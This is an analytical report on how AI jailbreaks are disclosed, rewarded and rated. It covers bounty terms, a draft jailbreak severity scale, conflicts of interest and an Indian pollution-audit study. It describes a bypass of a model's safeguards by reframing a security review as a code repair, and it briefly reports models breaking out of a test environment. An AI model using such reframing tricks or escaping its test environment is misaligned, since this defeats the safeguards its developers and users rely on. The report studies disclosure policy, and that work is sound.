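1. The finder reports the flaw to the vendor and explains how to trigger it. If the vendor doesn't answer, or the flaw affects several vendors, the finder can go to CERT/CC.
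2. The vendor acknowledges the report, so the finder knows that somebody has read it.
3. The vendor's engineers reproduce the flaw by following the finder's steps on their own copy of the software.
4. The finder keeps quiet for an agreed embargo while the vendor works out which products and versions have the flaw.
5. The vendor writes a fix, tests it and releases it.
6. The vendor, the finder or the coordinator publishes an advisory, which lists the affected versions, tells users what to install and usually credits the finder.

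Two international standards cover the vendor's side of software disclosure. ISO/IEC 29147 covers the steps outsiders see, which are receiving reports and publishing advisories. ISO/IEC 30111 covers the work inside the company, from checking a report to releasing the fix. Katie Moussouris, who read Amazon's report on Fable 5, co-wrote both. Neither standard sets a deadline in days, so a vendor can follow both and still be slow.

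In October 2000, CERT/CC announced that it would publish all newly reported flaws within 45 days, whether or not a patch was ready, as Menke reported in *CERT will publicize all new security vulnerabilities within 45 days* (2000). CERT/CC still uses this deadline, but under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* the date can move if attackers are already using the flaw, if the threat is unusually serious or trivial, or if the repair means changing an established standard. It also negotiates dates with vendors. The 45 days start when CERT/CC first tries to contact a vendor, so a vendor gains no time by not replying.

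### Does publicity speed up repairs?

The case for a deadline assumes that vendors work faster when they expect publicity. The main evidence comes from Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and their colleagues, who used records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a website that published software flaws. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), Arora, Krishnan and colleagues found that disclosure raised a vendor's chance of releasing a patch at any given moment by nearly two and a half times. In an earlier version, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (2006), they put the increase at 137% and estimated that immediate publication brought the patch forward by almost 29 days.

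Suppose a vendor has a 0.5% chance of releasing a patch for a flaw on any given day (an invented figure). Half of such flaws would still be unpatched after about 138 days. If the daily chance rose by 137%, to just under 1.2%, it would take about 58 days for the unpatched share to fall to half.

However, the blog The Shape of Code (2016) plotted how long flaws in the researchers' raw data from 2001 to 2003 went unpatched, and the curves did not fit the popular belief that publicity makes vendors patch faster. One possible reason is that the public and private flaws differed in severity. Arora and colleagues found that vendors fix severe flaws faster, so if finders tended to report those privately, the private group would seem to be patched faster, whatever the effect of publicity. A statistical model can adjust for severity, which a simple plot can't, but its result depends on getting the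 adjustment right.

The study also measured the effect of publication itself, whereas a deadline works mostly through the threat of publication. Google's Project Zero is better evidence on threats, since vendors met its original 90-day deadline for 85% of the flaws it reported, but it has no comparison group of vendors without a deadline. Overall, the evidence favours deadlines, at least where the vendor could have fixed the flaw sooner but put it off. Comparable figures for jailbreaks would be hard to collect, because developers' contracts keep many of the reports secret.

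Arora and colleagues also found that vendors responded more slowly to flaws that CERT/CC had not handled. They suggested this was because vendors communicated better with CERT/CC and valued its analysis. Vendors may find a report from a known coordinator harder to dismiss than one from a stranger.

### What a bounty buys

Under ordinary coordinated disclosure, the finder gets credit and keeps the right to publish. A bug bounty also offers money, but often limits that right. Under the May 2026 version of its public bounty policy, Anthropic promises to acknowledge a report within three business days, pays only the first person to report a given flaw, and decides "at our sole discretion" whether a vulnerability exists. The policy covers Anthropic's code and infrastructure but excludes jailbreaks.

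Anthropic writes that it fully supports researchers' right to publish and asks only to coordinate the timing. But a finder may not tell any third party even that the flaw exists until Anthropic has confirmed in writing, and the policy sets no deadline for Anthropic to answer. A bounty hunter would have broken these terms by describing an ordinary security flaw to officials within two days of finding it, as Andy Jassy did with the jailbreak.

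Under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure* policy, Anthropic now aims to publish flaws it finds in other people's software after 30 or 45 days, and it doesn't need their consent. It is hard to find a security reason for treating flaws in its own systems differently. Anthropic runs its own services and can often repair them without waiting for users to install anything, so it should be able to meet a deadline more easily than a volunteer who maintains free software. The simpler explanation is that each rule suits Anthropic in the role it has at the time.

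Vendors benefit from bounties because they get many testers and pay only for results. Skilled finders get an income and some legal protection. Users get more fixes, but they may never learn how long a flaw left them exposed, and they lose the pressure that a finder who is free to publish can put on a slow vendor.

OpenAI's rewards favour ordinary security flaws. It raised its top security bounty to $172,000 for exceptional critical findings (Pogorelec, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, 2026), but it pays $50,000 for a universal jailbreak that gets biological weapons advice. This gives a finder with the skills for both a clear reason to look for security flaws instead of jailbreaks. Payment also attracts reports from people who have found nothing. Google froze its open-source bounty in autumn 2026, when technology companies were complaining of a flood of poor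 reports written with AI (Garland, *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem*, 2026).

### What AI vendors accept

Piao, Woods and Li (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, collected the public disclosure policies of 264 companies that build AI products. Of these companies, 36% had no reporting channel and only 18% mentioned AI flaws. About half of those that develop models mentioned AI. The sample came from product lists by the research firm Gartner and included many small companies. The study could not capture the terms of private programmes, so it probably understates what the largest developers accept.

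Companies that did mention AI flaws were selective. The table counts how often policies declared the main types in or out of scope:

| Type of flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Copying the model itself (model extraction) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection, in which hidden text hijacks the model | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
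| Made-up facts (hallucination) | 1 | 6 |

Vendors almost always accept reports of model extraction, which threatens their own property, and usually reject reports of jailbreaks, which mostly threaten other people. Self-interest explains part of this, but vendors can also recognise a stolen model or a data leak more easily than a harmful answer. The reasons they gave most often for excluding AI flaws were that a report showed too little impact (eight vendors) or that the model was behaving as expected (seven). Five said that results weren't reproducible, and two said that they couldn't patch the problem.

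Even companies that look for flaws in other people's models can refuse reports about their own. Brave, which publicised the attacks on Perplexity's browser, told finders that "issues with models" were not valid vulnerabilities under its policy, though it offered another channel for reporting them, without rewards.

### Legal protection and the finder's motive

A finder who tests a system without permission risks a lawsuit or prosecution. CISA, the NSA and the Japanese and Dutch cybersecurity centres jointly advise software suppliers to set up disclosure programmes that let researchers report flaws without fear of undue legal action or retaliation. Many companies therefore offer a safe harbour, a promise not to sue people who follow the programme's rules. Piao and colleagues found a safe harbour in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI and 18% of those that didn't.

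Anthropic's safe harbour may not cover jailbreaks. It protects people who research and disclose vulnerabilities "in accordance with this Policy", and the policy puts jailbreaks out of scope, although it invites people to email them. Anthropic alone decides whether someone acted in good faith. In the United States, the Justice Department has told federal prosecutors since 2022 not to charge good-faith security researchers under the main hacking law, but this doesn't stop a company from suing or closing an account.

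A long-standing principle of coordinated disclosure is to presume that people who report flaws mean well. Piao and colleagues sorted the contents of disclosure policies into 15 elements, including scope, rewards and restrictions on who can take part, none of which concerns a finder's investments, employer or clients. The restrictions mostly exclude people who are from certain countries or under sanctions. The two ISO standards address vendors, so they don't require finders to declare anything.

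The terms for legal protection come closest to a rule about motive. Anthropic presumes good faith only if a finder tests its systems for the "sole purpose" of finding vulnerabilities and reporting them to Anthropic, and doesn't demand payment as a condition of disclosure. The Justice Department's definition of good-faith research has a similar limit. Read literally, such a limit would exclude a short seller, and probably a rival seeking marketing material. But Anthropic doesn't ask about such interests, so it would usually learn of them too late or not at all. A strict reading would also give a finder with such an interest a reason to publish without reporting to the developer, which the safe harbour should prevent.

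### Why indifference to motive worked for software

Software companies could mostly ignore a finder's motive because other people could check the important parts of the report. An engineer who follows the steps in a report sees the same failure, whoever wrote it. After the vendor releases a patch, anyone with the old and new versions can confirm that the attack has stopped working. MedSec and CTS Labs both had reasons to want bad news about the companies they investigated, but other people still confirmed the flaws they reported.

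Even in software, technical checks don't solve every problem. Both of those companies' reports caused trouble because of their timing. Fixed deadlines like Project Zero's helped with timing problems. Technical checks and fixed deadlines helped protect software disclosure from a finder's motives, but both are weaker for AI models.

A model can give different answers to the same prompt, so one failed attempt to reproduce a flaw is weak evidence that the flaw isn't real. In March 2026, OpenAI opened a public safety bounty that covers prompt injection if the attack works at least 50% of the time (OpenAI, 2026). An injection that works one time in ten doesn't qualify, but an attacker who put it on a page that 1,000 agents read could expect to hijack about 100 of them. Engineers and the person who reported such an attack can also honestly disagree about whether it works, because if the engineers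 try it five times, there is a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that it fails every time.

A flaw in an AI model may appear in only some attempts, and both finders and developers can exploit this. A finder who wants attention can report one success and leave out 30 failures, while a developer that wants to close the case can stop after five attempts. Requiring both to state how many times they tried would make it harder for either to mislead. Outsiders may still be unable to rerun the original test later, because a developer can change a hosted model overnight, whereas a researcher who studies ordinary software can keep the old version.

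People also find it harder to agree on what counts as harm from an AI flaw than from a software flaw. Finders and software vendors often disagree about severity, but everyone accepts that something has gone wrong if a stranger can read another customer's files. When a model explains how to exploit a bug, the harm depends on how much the explanation adds to what an attacker could already do, and Anthropic could argue that Amazon's finding added almost nothing.

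A third difficulty is that nobody can say exactly when a jailbreak is fixed. Google told finders that fully mitigating jailbreaks "may be completely infeasible", and GitHub accepts some low risks to preserve usability. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, by Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), disputes Google's related claim that repairs need long-term effort, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Rich Barton-Cooper works at MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests safeguards for several developers.

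Anthropic blocked Amazon's technique in under three weeks, but the block may not stop reworded versions, and it interfered with some harmless coding requests. A developer can therefore announce a fix that works for one prompt and mislead people about whether it works for similar ones. An embargo that lasts until the developer has fixed the problem could end almost at once or never, depending on how the developer defines "fixed". An embargo that lasts a set number of days doesn't depend on that definition.

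Finally, one jailbreak may work on many developers' models. Software has shared flaws too, and CERT/CC exists partly to handle them, so this problem comes more from a lack of institutions than from the nature of AI. For example, no coordinator handled disclosure after models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into real systems in tests that the security firm Irregular ran in May 2026. Irregular says that all the breaches were part of the same issue and that it told the developers in late July. Constantin (2026) reports in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that the developers then disclosed separately over seven weeks, with Google last.

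The fault was in the test environment, not in the models' safeguards, so this wasn't a jailbreak. Each company chose when to admit its part, and for months the public read about what looked like several unrelated breakouts. CERT/CC's usual 45-day disclosure period would have taken nearly as long, but a coordinator could have published one notice covering all four companies.

### The programmes open to finders in 2026

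Barton-Cooper and Gleave found in August that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a concrete way to report jailbreaks. The reward in the second row comes from *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

| Developer and type of jailbreak | Who can report | Top reward | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, cyberattacks with Fable 5 | Anyone | None | No confidentiality agreement, but the finder coordinates the date of publication with Anthropic |
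| Anthropic, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | People it accepts or invites | $35,000 | Applies even to jailbreaks it has fixed, unless it consents |
| OpenAI, biological weapons | People it accepts | $50,000 | Applies to prompts, outputs, findings and communications |
| Google | Any user, through feedback buttons or a legal form | None | No agreement, and no promise to act |
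| Meta | No programme takes them | None | No agreement |
| SpaceXAI, formerly xAI | Anyone, by email | None | No agreement, and no promise to act |

The Future of Life Institute's 2025 comparison of seven companies found no bounty for universal jailbreaks at two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI, the developer of GLM-5.3.

OpenAI made its bounty programme for biological risks permanent in July 2026 and doubled the reward from $25,000 to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). The version launched in April required a finder to get answers to five dangerous questions with one prompt, without triggering moderation (OpenAI, *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, 2026). Anthropic's earlier *Constitutional Classifiers* test counted a jailbreak as universal only if the model gave detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. A high bar makes sense for a top prize, but it also lets a developer truthfully report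 no universal jailbreaks after somebody has extracted nine answers out of ten. OpenAI may pay smaller awards for partial successes, at its discretion.

OpenAI's public safety bounty excludes jailbreaks, though OpenAI may consider a flaw that leads directly to harm and has a clear remedy. According to the Effective Altruism Forum post, the programme had rewarded only six reports, and the average payment over three months was $250, the minimum. These figures could mean that the systems were robust, that few people had looked, or that OpenAI judged reports harshly. OpenAI doesn't publish rejected reports, so outsiders can't tell which.

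Barton-Cooper's own experience with SpaceXAI was worse. In October 2025 he emailed the company a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply. SpaceXAI may have acted on the report without telling him, but an acknowledgement is meant to let the finder know. He and Gleave suspect that fear of liability also keeps developers silent, since a record of a known danger could later help someone suing the company. That is plausible, but having too few staff to answer reports would explain the silence equally well.

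Both men have an interest here, since Barton-Cooper looks for jailbreaks and Gleave's organisation could gain influence and work from a more open system. The contract terms they criticise are easy to check, and OpenAI's own page confirms how much its confidentiality agreement covers. They exaggerate slightly when they write that a researcher outside the bounty programmes has nowhere safe to report a weapons jailbreak. Anthropic's May policy gives an email address for jailbreaks, though it doesn't explain what the sender may publish afterwards or whether anybody will reply.

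### Anthropic's open and closed programmes

Anthropic opened its programme for cyber jailbreaks after the Fable 5 shutdown. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, people who find a jailbreak through that programme are allowed to report it to other affected developers as well, but the terms of the closed programme for chemical and biological risks do not make clear whether finders can do this.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure, because Anthropic badly needed to show the government that it handled cyber jailbreaks well. There is also a safety argument for the difference. A vendor can patch the program that a cyberattack exploits, but nobody can withdraw the instructions for a chemical weapon once they are public. This justifies keeping the model's answers secret indefinitely, and the prompt secret for as long as it works on any major model. It doesn't justify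 hiding that a jailbreak existed, how serious it was or how long the repair took, so pressure seems the better explanation for the difference on those points.

One programme requires a finder who wants its $35,000 to stay silent, but a finder who wants publicity, or works for a competitor, can use the open programme and lose nothing. Neither programme appears to ask finders to declare a financial interest. OpenAI comes closest, because its application form asks for a name, affiliation and experience, but an affiliation doesn't show whether the finder owns shares or who is paying for the work.

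| | Coordinated disclosure in software | Software bounty | AI jailbreak programmes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | The vendor, or a coordinator such as CERT/CC | The vendor, often through a platform such as HackerOne | The developer that runs the programme |
| Deadline | 45 days at CERT/CC, 90 at Project Zero | Often none | None published |
| Right to publish | The finder keeps it | Often needs the vendor's agreement | After agreeing a date in Anthropic's cyber programme, and only with consent in the weapons programmes |
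| Who grades the flaw | The vendor, but the finder can publish a different view | The vendor | The developer, often by criteria it doesn't publish |
| Declaration of interests | Not required | Not required | Not required, though OpenAI asks for an affiliation |

The interests of whoever receives a flaw report matter more when the finder cannot publish. A software vendor that plays down a flaw risks contradiction when the finder publishes, whereas an AI developer whose contract forbids publication can rate a jailbreak as minor and expect no public challenge.

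Finders can also go to 0DIN, a bounty programme that accepts jailbreaks for many developers' models. While Fable 5 was offline, 0DIN announced that it already had 11 jailbreaks for the model. The announcement was good publicity for 0DIN, and we can't tell from the count alone whether any of the 11 did more than get a harmless request through the safety margin.

Some evaluators have begun to write their own rules. Transluce, a non-profit, will generally tell the developer first and publish within 60 days under its August 2026 *Responsible Disclosure Policy*. It may also warn other developers whose models could share the flaw, and may give no notice to a company that retaliates against researchers. The policy treats universal jailbreaks as security flaws, subject to the 60-day limit, but handles problems such as flattery or manipulation case by case, because publicity may help people choose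 a safer product and is of little use to attackers. It also makes an exception for binding agreements with developers. Transluce signed one with OpenAI in November, so the 60-day limit may not apply to what it finds there.

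## Who decides how serious a jailbreak is

Developers can't fix every jailbreak at once, so they have to rank them, and much of what happens next depends on the ranking. The need to rank them won't go away. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reports that Apostol Vassilev of NIST published a proof in June 2026 that no finite set of guardrails can stop every hostile prompt.

Anthropic plans to base its response to a jailbreak on how severe it is, and for the worst ones it will start deploying preliminary defences as soon as it confirms the rating. Its example of the worst kind is a jailbreak that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks, which is a very high bar. It also wants governments to use ratings, because in June officials had no agreed standard for when to act. If Andy Jassy could have told Treasury Secretary Bessent where Amazon's finding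 stood on a recognised scale, Bessent would have had a firmer basis for judging it than a description over the telephone. So whoever writes the scale or assigns the rating can influence whether a model stays on sale.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In early July 2026, as Fable 5 came back, Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. It has five levels. The lowest, CJS-0, is for findings that are merely informational, and the four above it run from low through medium and high to critical, which is CJS-4. Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. A rater scores a jailbreak on four axes:

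| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Other tools or weaker models can do the same | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many |
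| Ease of weaponization | How little effort it takes to turn the known technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | Already public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

The rater then works out the level:

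1. Score capability gain. If it is 0, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0.
2. Otherwise, score the other three axes and add up all four.
3. Convert the total into a provisional level.
4. Raise the level if the total seems to understate the danger. Nobody may lower it.

Reasons for raising a jailbreak's severity level include a hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software, a fix that will take a long time, and other open findings that make the jailbreak worse when combined with it.

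Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, gives an example from each end of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that turns off safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is CJS-4. A harmless example of SQL injection, a common attack on databases, is CJS-0 if it comes from ordinary tutorials.

The rater adds the scores, so a point for discoverability counts as much as a point for capability gain. A dangerous technique that few people know can therefore get the same total as a milder one that everybody knows. That is reasonable for deciding what to fix immediately, but less so for deciding how worried to be about the model, since the little-known technique can leak.

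The rule against lowering a level stops a developer from scoring a jailbreak honestly on each axis and then reducing its overall level. It doesn't constrain the axis scores themselves, and a capability gain score of 0 makes a jailbreak CJS-0 regardless of its other scores. A jailbreak that is public, easy to use and effective on many tasks is still CJS-0 if its capability gain is 0, but if that score is 1, its high scores on the other three axes all count. A developer that wants a low rating therefore has far more to gain from arguing a 1 down to a 0 than from arguing a 4 down to a 3. It is also unclear whether a rater can raise a jailbreak above CJS-0 once scoring has stopped.

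### Log4Shell in 2021 and now

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j, a logging tool that many Java applications use. When the flaw became public in December 2021, NIST scored it 10 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the standard scale for software flaws (Beraud, 2024).

A jailbreak's severity rating depends partly on what other tools can already do. If somebody had jailbroken a model in December 2021 and got it to find Log4Shell before any other tool could, the capability gain would have been very large. Even if the technique had worked on nothing else, and so scored 0 for breadth, a rater could have raised the level because the flaw was new, critical and in software used everywhere. If somebody jailbreaks a model today and gets the same answer, the capability gain is 0 and the jailbreak is CJS-0, because every scanner now detects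 Log4Shell.

The CVSS Base score covers features of a flaw that stay constant over time and across users, according to the *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* specification from FIRST, the association that maintains the scale. Separate groups of metrics cover current threats and a particular user's systems. Log4Shell therefore keeps its 10, because an unpatched server is as easy to break into now as it was when the flaw was disclosed. A jailbreak rating instead measures how much worse off the world is because a particular model gave a particular answer. If attackers could get the answer elsewhere, blocking it protects nobody and inconveniences defenders.

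That is a good argument for a moving baseline, but the rating then depends on a comparison that somebody has to design and run.

### Two scores for Amazon's finding

Amazon's finding is CJS-0 according to Anthropic's retest. Weaker models could produce the same results, so the capability gain is 0 and the other axes don't affect the rating.

Now assume that the bypass could also have unlocked harder tasks. Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's refusal by asking it to repair code instead of reviewing it for security problems. If the same request had also led Fable 5 to vulnerabilities that only a Mythos-level model can find, the score would look very different:

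| Axis | On Anthropic's retest | If the bypass unlocks harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0 | High, because it would speed up experts |
| Breadth | Not scored | Above 0, since it worked on several flaws |
| Ease of weaponization | Not scored | Low or middling, since the researchers did several steps by hand |
| Discoverability | Not scored | Anything from 0 to the maximum |
| Level | CJS-0 | High or above would be easy to defend |

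Anthropic would presumably accept the capability score in the right-hand column. The same draft says that a jailbreak must not reach malicious actors if it lets Fable 5 reliably find types of vulnerability that no other model can. The dispute is over whether Amazon's technique could do that. Anthropic scored the output Amazon's researchers got, but officials were worried about what other people might get with the same technique.

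The draft mostly supports Anthropic's reading, since capability gain measures what a successful jailbreak gives an attacker. But breadth measures what else the technique works on, so a rater has to look beyond the first output to score it. The draft puts capability gain before breadth, and a rater who gives the first output 0 for capability gain never scores breadth. A finder who demonstrates a powerful technique on an easy target, perhaps out of caution, can therefore receive a CJS-0.

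Anthropic's list of what its classifiers should block puts exploit development under "high-risk dual use", which Fable 5 is supposed to refuse whether or not other models can do it. In one case Amazon's researchers got exploit code, so the safeguards let through something they were meant to stop, even though the result was of no consequence by the severity scale. Both assessments can be true, but a company under pressure will prefer to quote the scale.

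### A test that could decide between them

The disagreement is mostly empirical. A tester could run Fable 5, with Amazon's technique and the safeguards it had on 11 June, on vulnerabilities of increasing difficulty, including some that Mythos 5 can find and exploit but weaker public models can't. The tester would then compare Fable 5's success rate with those of Mythos 5 and the weaker models. If Fable 5 solved hard tasks that the weaker models failed, the capability gain was above 0. Anthropic was right if the classifiers intervened as the tasks got harder.

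The tester would need to report success rates, which Anthropic didn't do for its retest. Under the draft, output that is often wrong counts for less, because an attacker needs expertise to pick out the parts that work. So if Fable 5 produced the exploit nine times in ten and Haiku 4.5 once in twenty, "every model can do it" would be true but would hide the difference in reliability. That difference would matter little for an exploit, which an attacker can run to see if it works, and more for a list of suspected flaws that somebody has to check by hand.

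The number of hard tasks matters too. If Fable 5 failed 50 out of 50, the tester could be 95% confident that its true success rate on such tasks was below about 6%. But even at a 3% success rate, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic monitors accounts for misuse and might close the attacker's well before the hundredth attempt, so the test should leave the monitoring on.

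Anthropic could run this test, since it has Mythos 5 and presumably the old classifiers. CAISI may already have run a similar one, because it tested the safeguards from before and after the repair. Amazon's researchers had access to Mythos, so they could have tried harder tasks in June, and may have done so. The public would learn more from a published result by any of them than from another argument about the exploit demonstration.

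### Which tools count as already available

Raters can agree on everything a jailbroken model did and still disagree about the baseline. They could compare it with:

- scanners and other conventional tools, which detect many known flaws but might miss the new ones that Amazon's researchers planted
- public AI models used in the ordinary way
- public AI models that somebody has also jailbroken

Anthropic didn't say whether the other models in its retest complied with a plain request or needed the same trick as Fable 5. Attackers already had the capability if a plain request was enough. But if the other models needed the trick, the retest showed that models from several developers shared a flaw, which is less reassuring.

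If jailbroken models counted toward the baseline, the weakest safeguards in the industry would set it. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports tests in which Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 were each jailbroken for under $300. A developer with much stronger safeguards could then rate a jailbreak of its own model as CJS-0, because users could get the same help from a competitor's model for a few hundred dollars.

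The logic can also become circular. Suppose one jailbreak gets the same dangerous exploit out of four developers' models, and no other tool can produce it. Each developer compares its own model with the other three, finds no capability gain and rates the jailbreak CJS-0. None of them has an urgent reason to fix it, although an attacker could not get the exploit if all four fixed it. Developers could avoid this by comparing the jailbreak with what an attacker could do without any of the four models.

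The bounty programme 0DIN takes the opposite approach with a rival scale, on which a technique scores higher the more models and vendors it affects. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes a technique that gets through ten models' defences as fundamentally more dangerous than one that breaks a single model. The four developers' shared jailbreak would score highly on this scale. But the scale doesn't account for what existing tools can already do, so a technique that extracts textbook material from ten models could score highly too. This approach also suits 0DIN's business of finding flaws across many vendors.

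The baseline rises whenever somebody releases a more capable model. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that proposed a common scale in November, had acknowledged the general problem earlier in the year. Its *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) notes that what counts as an advanced capability today may become "commonplace defensive practice". The same capability may also become commonplace among attackers. A severity score that compares a jailbreak only with existing tools falls in either case, so a falling score doesn't show that the world has become safer.

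Anthropic assessed the open-weight model GLM-5.3 in September. Whatever that model can do is now permanently part of the baseline, so the closer it comes to Mythos Preview, the less an attacker gains by jailbreaking a comparable closed model. Anthropic found that the two were close, which helped its case against releasing such weights and could also justify lower severity ratings for jailbreaks of its own models. Nothing suggests that Anthropic had this in mind, but a company that benefits from a higher baseline shouldn't be the one that measures it.

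### Confidentiality and the discoverability score

Under the draft, a technique scores 0 for discoverability if it takes months of specialist work "and/or" a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, so confidentiality alone is enough. A technique gets the maximum score if it is so easy to find that it might as well be public, which means an easy technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential meets the criteria for both scores.

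Amazon's technique was close to this. A rater could give it 0 by stressing that Amazon had told only Anthropic and the government, or a high score by stressing that the researchers had needed at most two days to find it. By 15 June, news outlets had described its outline, so the argument for 0 no longer held, even though nobody had made the technique more powerful.

Counting confidentiality in the score makes sense, because fewer attackers can use a technique they haven't heard of. But the developer will usually decide whom to trust, and it can obtain confidentiality by contract. A developer that requires silence from finders lowers the scores of the jailbreaks they report. A finder who wants a high score, to build a reputation or damage a competitor, can raise it by publishing. If a developer ever tied its bounties to the total score, finders who responsibly kept a jailbreak confidential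 would earn less for it. Anthropic's open programme for cyber jailbreaks pays nothing, so it doesn't have this problem yet.

### The companies that drafted it

Anthropic is drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other members of Project Glasswing. The other Glasswing members depend on Anthropic for access to Mythos.

Amazon and Google own shares in Anthropic, so they gain from low ratings for jailbreaks of Anthropic's models, but they also compete with it and so gain from high ones. These interests may partly cancel out. But every developer in the group expects people to jailbreak its own models, so they all gain from a scale that makes low ratings easy to justify, such as one with a generous baseline. Those whom a jailbreak could harm, such as hospitals running old software, have no comparable say, though Anthropic has invited anyone to comment by email.

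The draft still has merit. It was written by people who know more about jailbreaks than almost anybody else, it rules out lowering a level after scoring, and its method is public, so others can criticise it. The present alternative is worse. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that each developer grades jailbreaks by its own opaque criteria, so a flaw one company treats as top severity might "barely raise an eyebrow" at another.

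Resilient Cyber, a newsletter on software security, called the four axes a solid foundation but argued that a scale owned by the companies whose models it rates will lack credibility. Its author would prefer the work to move to an organisation such as OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance and is developing its own AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). He discloses that he is a founding member of the AIVSS project. The project's other founding members include people from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, along with NIST, the NSA and CISA. Moving the scale to OWASP would add people with other interests but wouldn't remove the developers.

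### What CVSS scores are worth

Software has had a common severity scale, CVSS, for about two decades, and its raters still disagree, even when they have nothing at stake. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder et al., 2024) surveyed 196 CVSS users and found that they scored some metrics inconsistently for very common types of flaw. In a follow-up with 59 participants, 68% gave the same flaws different severity ratings than before.

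Vendors and public databases disagree too. In 2023 the security company VulnCheck looked at flaws with two severity scores in NIST's National Vulnerability Database, typically one from NIST and one from the vendor. The two scores differed for more than half of these flaws.

A single disagreement between a finder and a developer is weak evidence of bias, but a pattern would be stronger evidence. Suppose the two sides disagree about 20 jailbreaks. If honest disagreements went either way equally often, the developer would give the lower rating in 15 or more of them only about 2% of the time. That would show that somebody's ratings were skewed, but not whether the developer was understating the flaws or the finders were overstating them. Ratings by people who don't know whose model they are grading could help tell which. Outsiders can look for such patterns in software because the database publishes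 both scores, but for jailbreaks they usually see only the developer's.

Even a consistent score can be a poor guide to which flaws to fix first. Resilient Cyber cites research which found that fixing software flaws by CVSS severity alone works no better than picking them at random. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which estimates the chance that attackers will use a flaw in the next 30 days, can give an organisation the same protection for about an eighth of the repair work. In 2026 CISA switched the basis for federal agencies' repair deadlines from CVSS to SSVC, a decision procedure that takes account of whether attackers are already using a flaw.

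The CJS scale has no axis for actual use by attackers, although Anthropic's example of the worst class of jailbreak includes it. The scale also leaves out what the jailbroken model can reach. The newsletter's author gives the example of one technique used on a customer-service chatbot and on an agent that controls a company's live infrastructure. The draft scale would give both the same score. CVSS lets users adjust scores for their own systems, but most organisations didn't bother, and he expects most won't with CJS either.

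### From a draft to a standard

In November the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own rating system, modelled on CVSS. Ferreira reported that it grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely match three of the four axes in Anthropic's draft. The forum has listed its members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so its backing could bring in OpenAI and Meta, which Anthropic hadn't named among its drafting partners. It wouldn't bring in Z.ai, DeepSeek or SpaceXAI, whose models help set the baseline.

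The drafters also need governments to accept the ratings, since an official's decision can matter more than any developer's. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) notes that the White House is keeping its own framework for evaluating models private. A developer that rates a jailbreak CJS-0 can't tell whether officials would use the same baseline or again act on fears about what the next jailbreak might do.

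## What other fields show about controlling conflicts of interest

A severity scale defines what a rater measures, but it doesn't change who chooses or pays the rater. Other fields have tried changing both, and researchers have measured the effects in a few cases. The strongest study took place in factories in western India.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many polluting plants to have outside auditors measure their emissions three times a year. Plants chose and paid their own auditors. The state's pollution board could strike off an auditor for false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, less than it cost to take the samples properly, so some auditors were probably not taking them.

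Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the board over two years. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and put about half of them, chosen at random, under new rules:

1. A random draw decided which auditor each plant got.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work and make a small profit.
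3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to measure a random 20% of the readings again, typically about ten days later.
4. In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates. In the colleges' rechecks, 59% did. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19% of the rechecks. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings under the old rules falsely showed that a plant was within the limit. The new rules cut these false readings by about 80%.

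Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported higher pollution at the plants covered by the new rules. The reform therefore changed how existing auditors behaved, rather than only attracting more honest ones.

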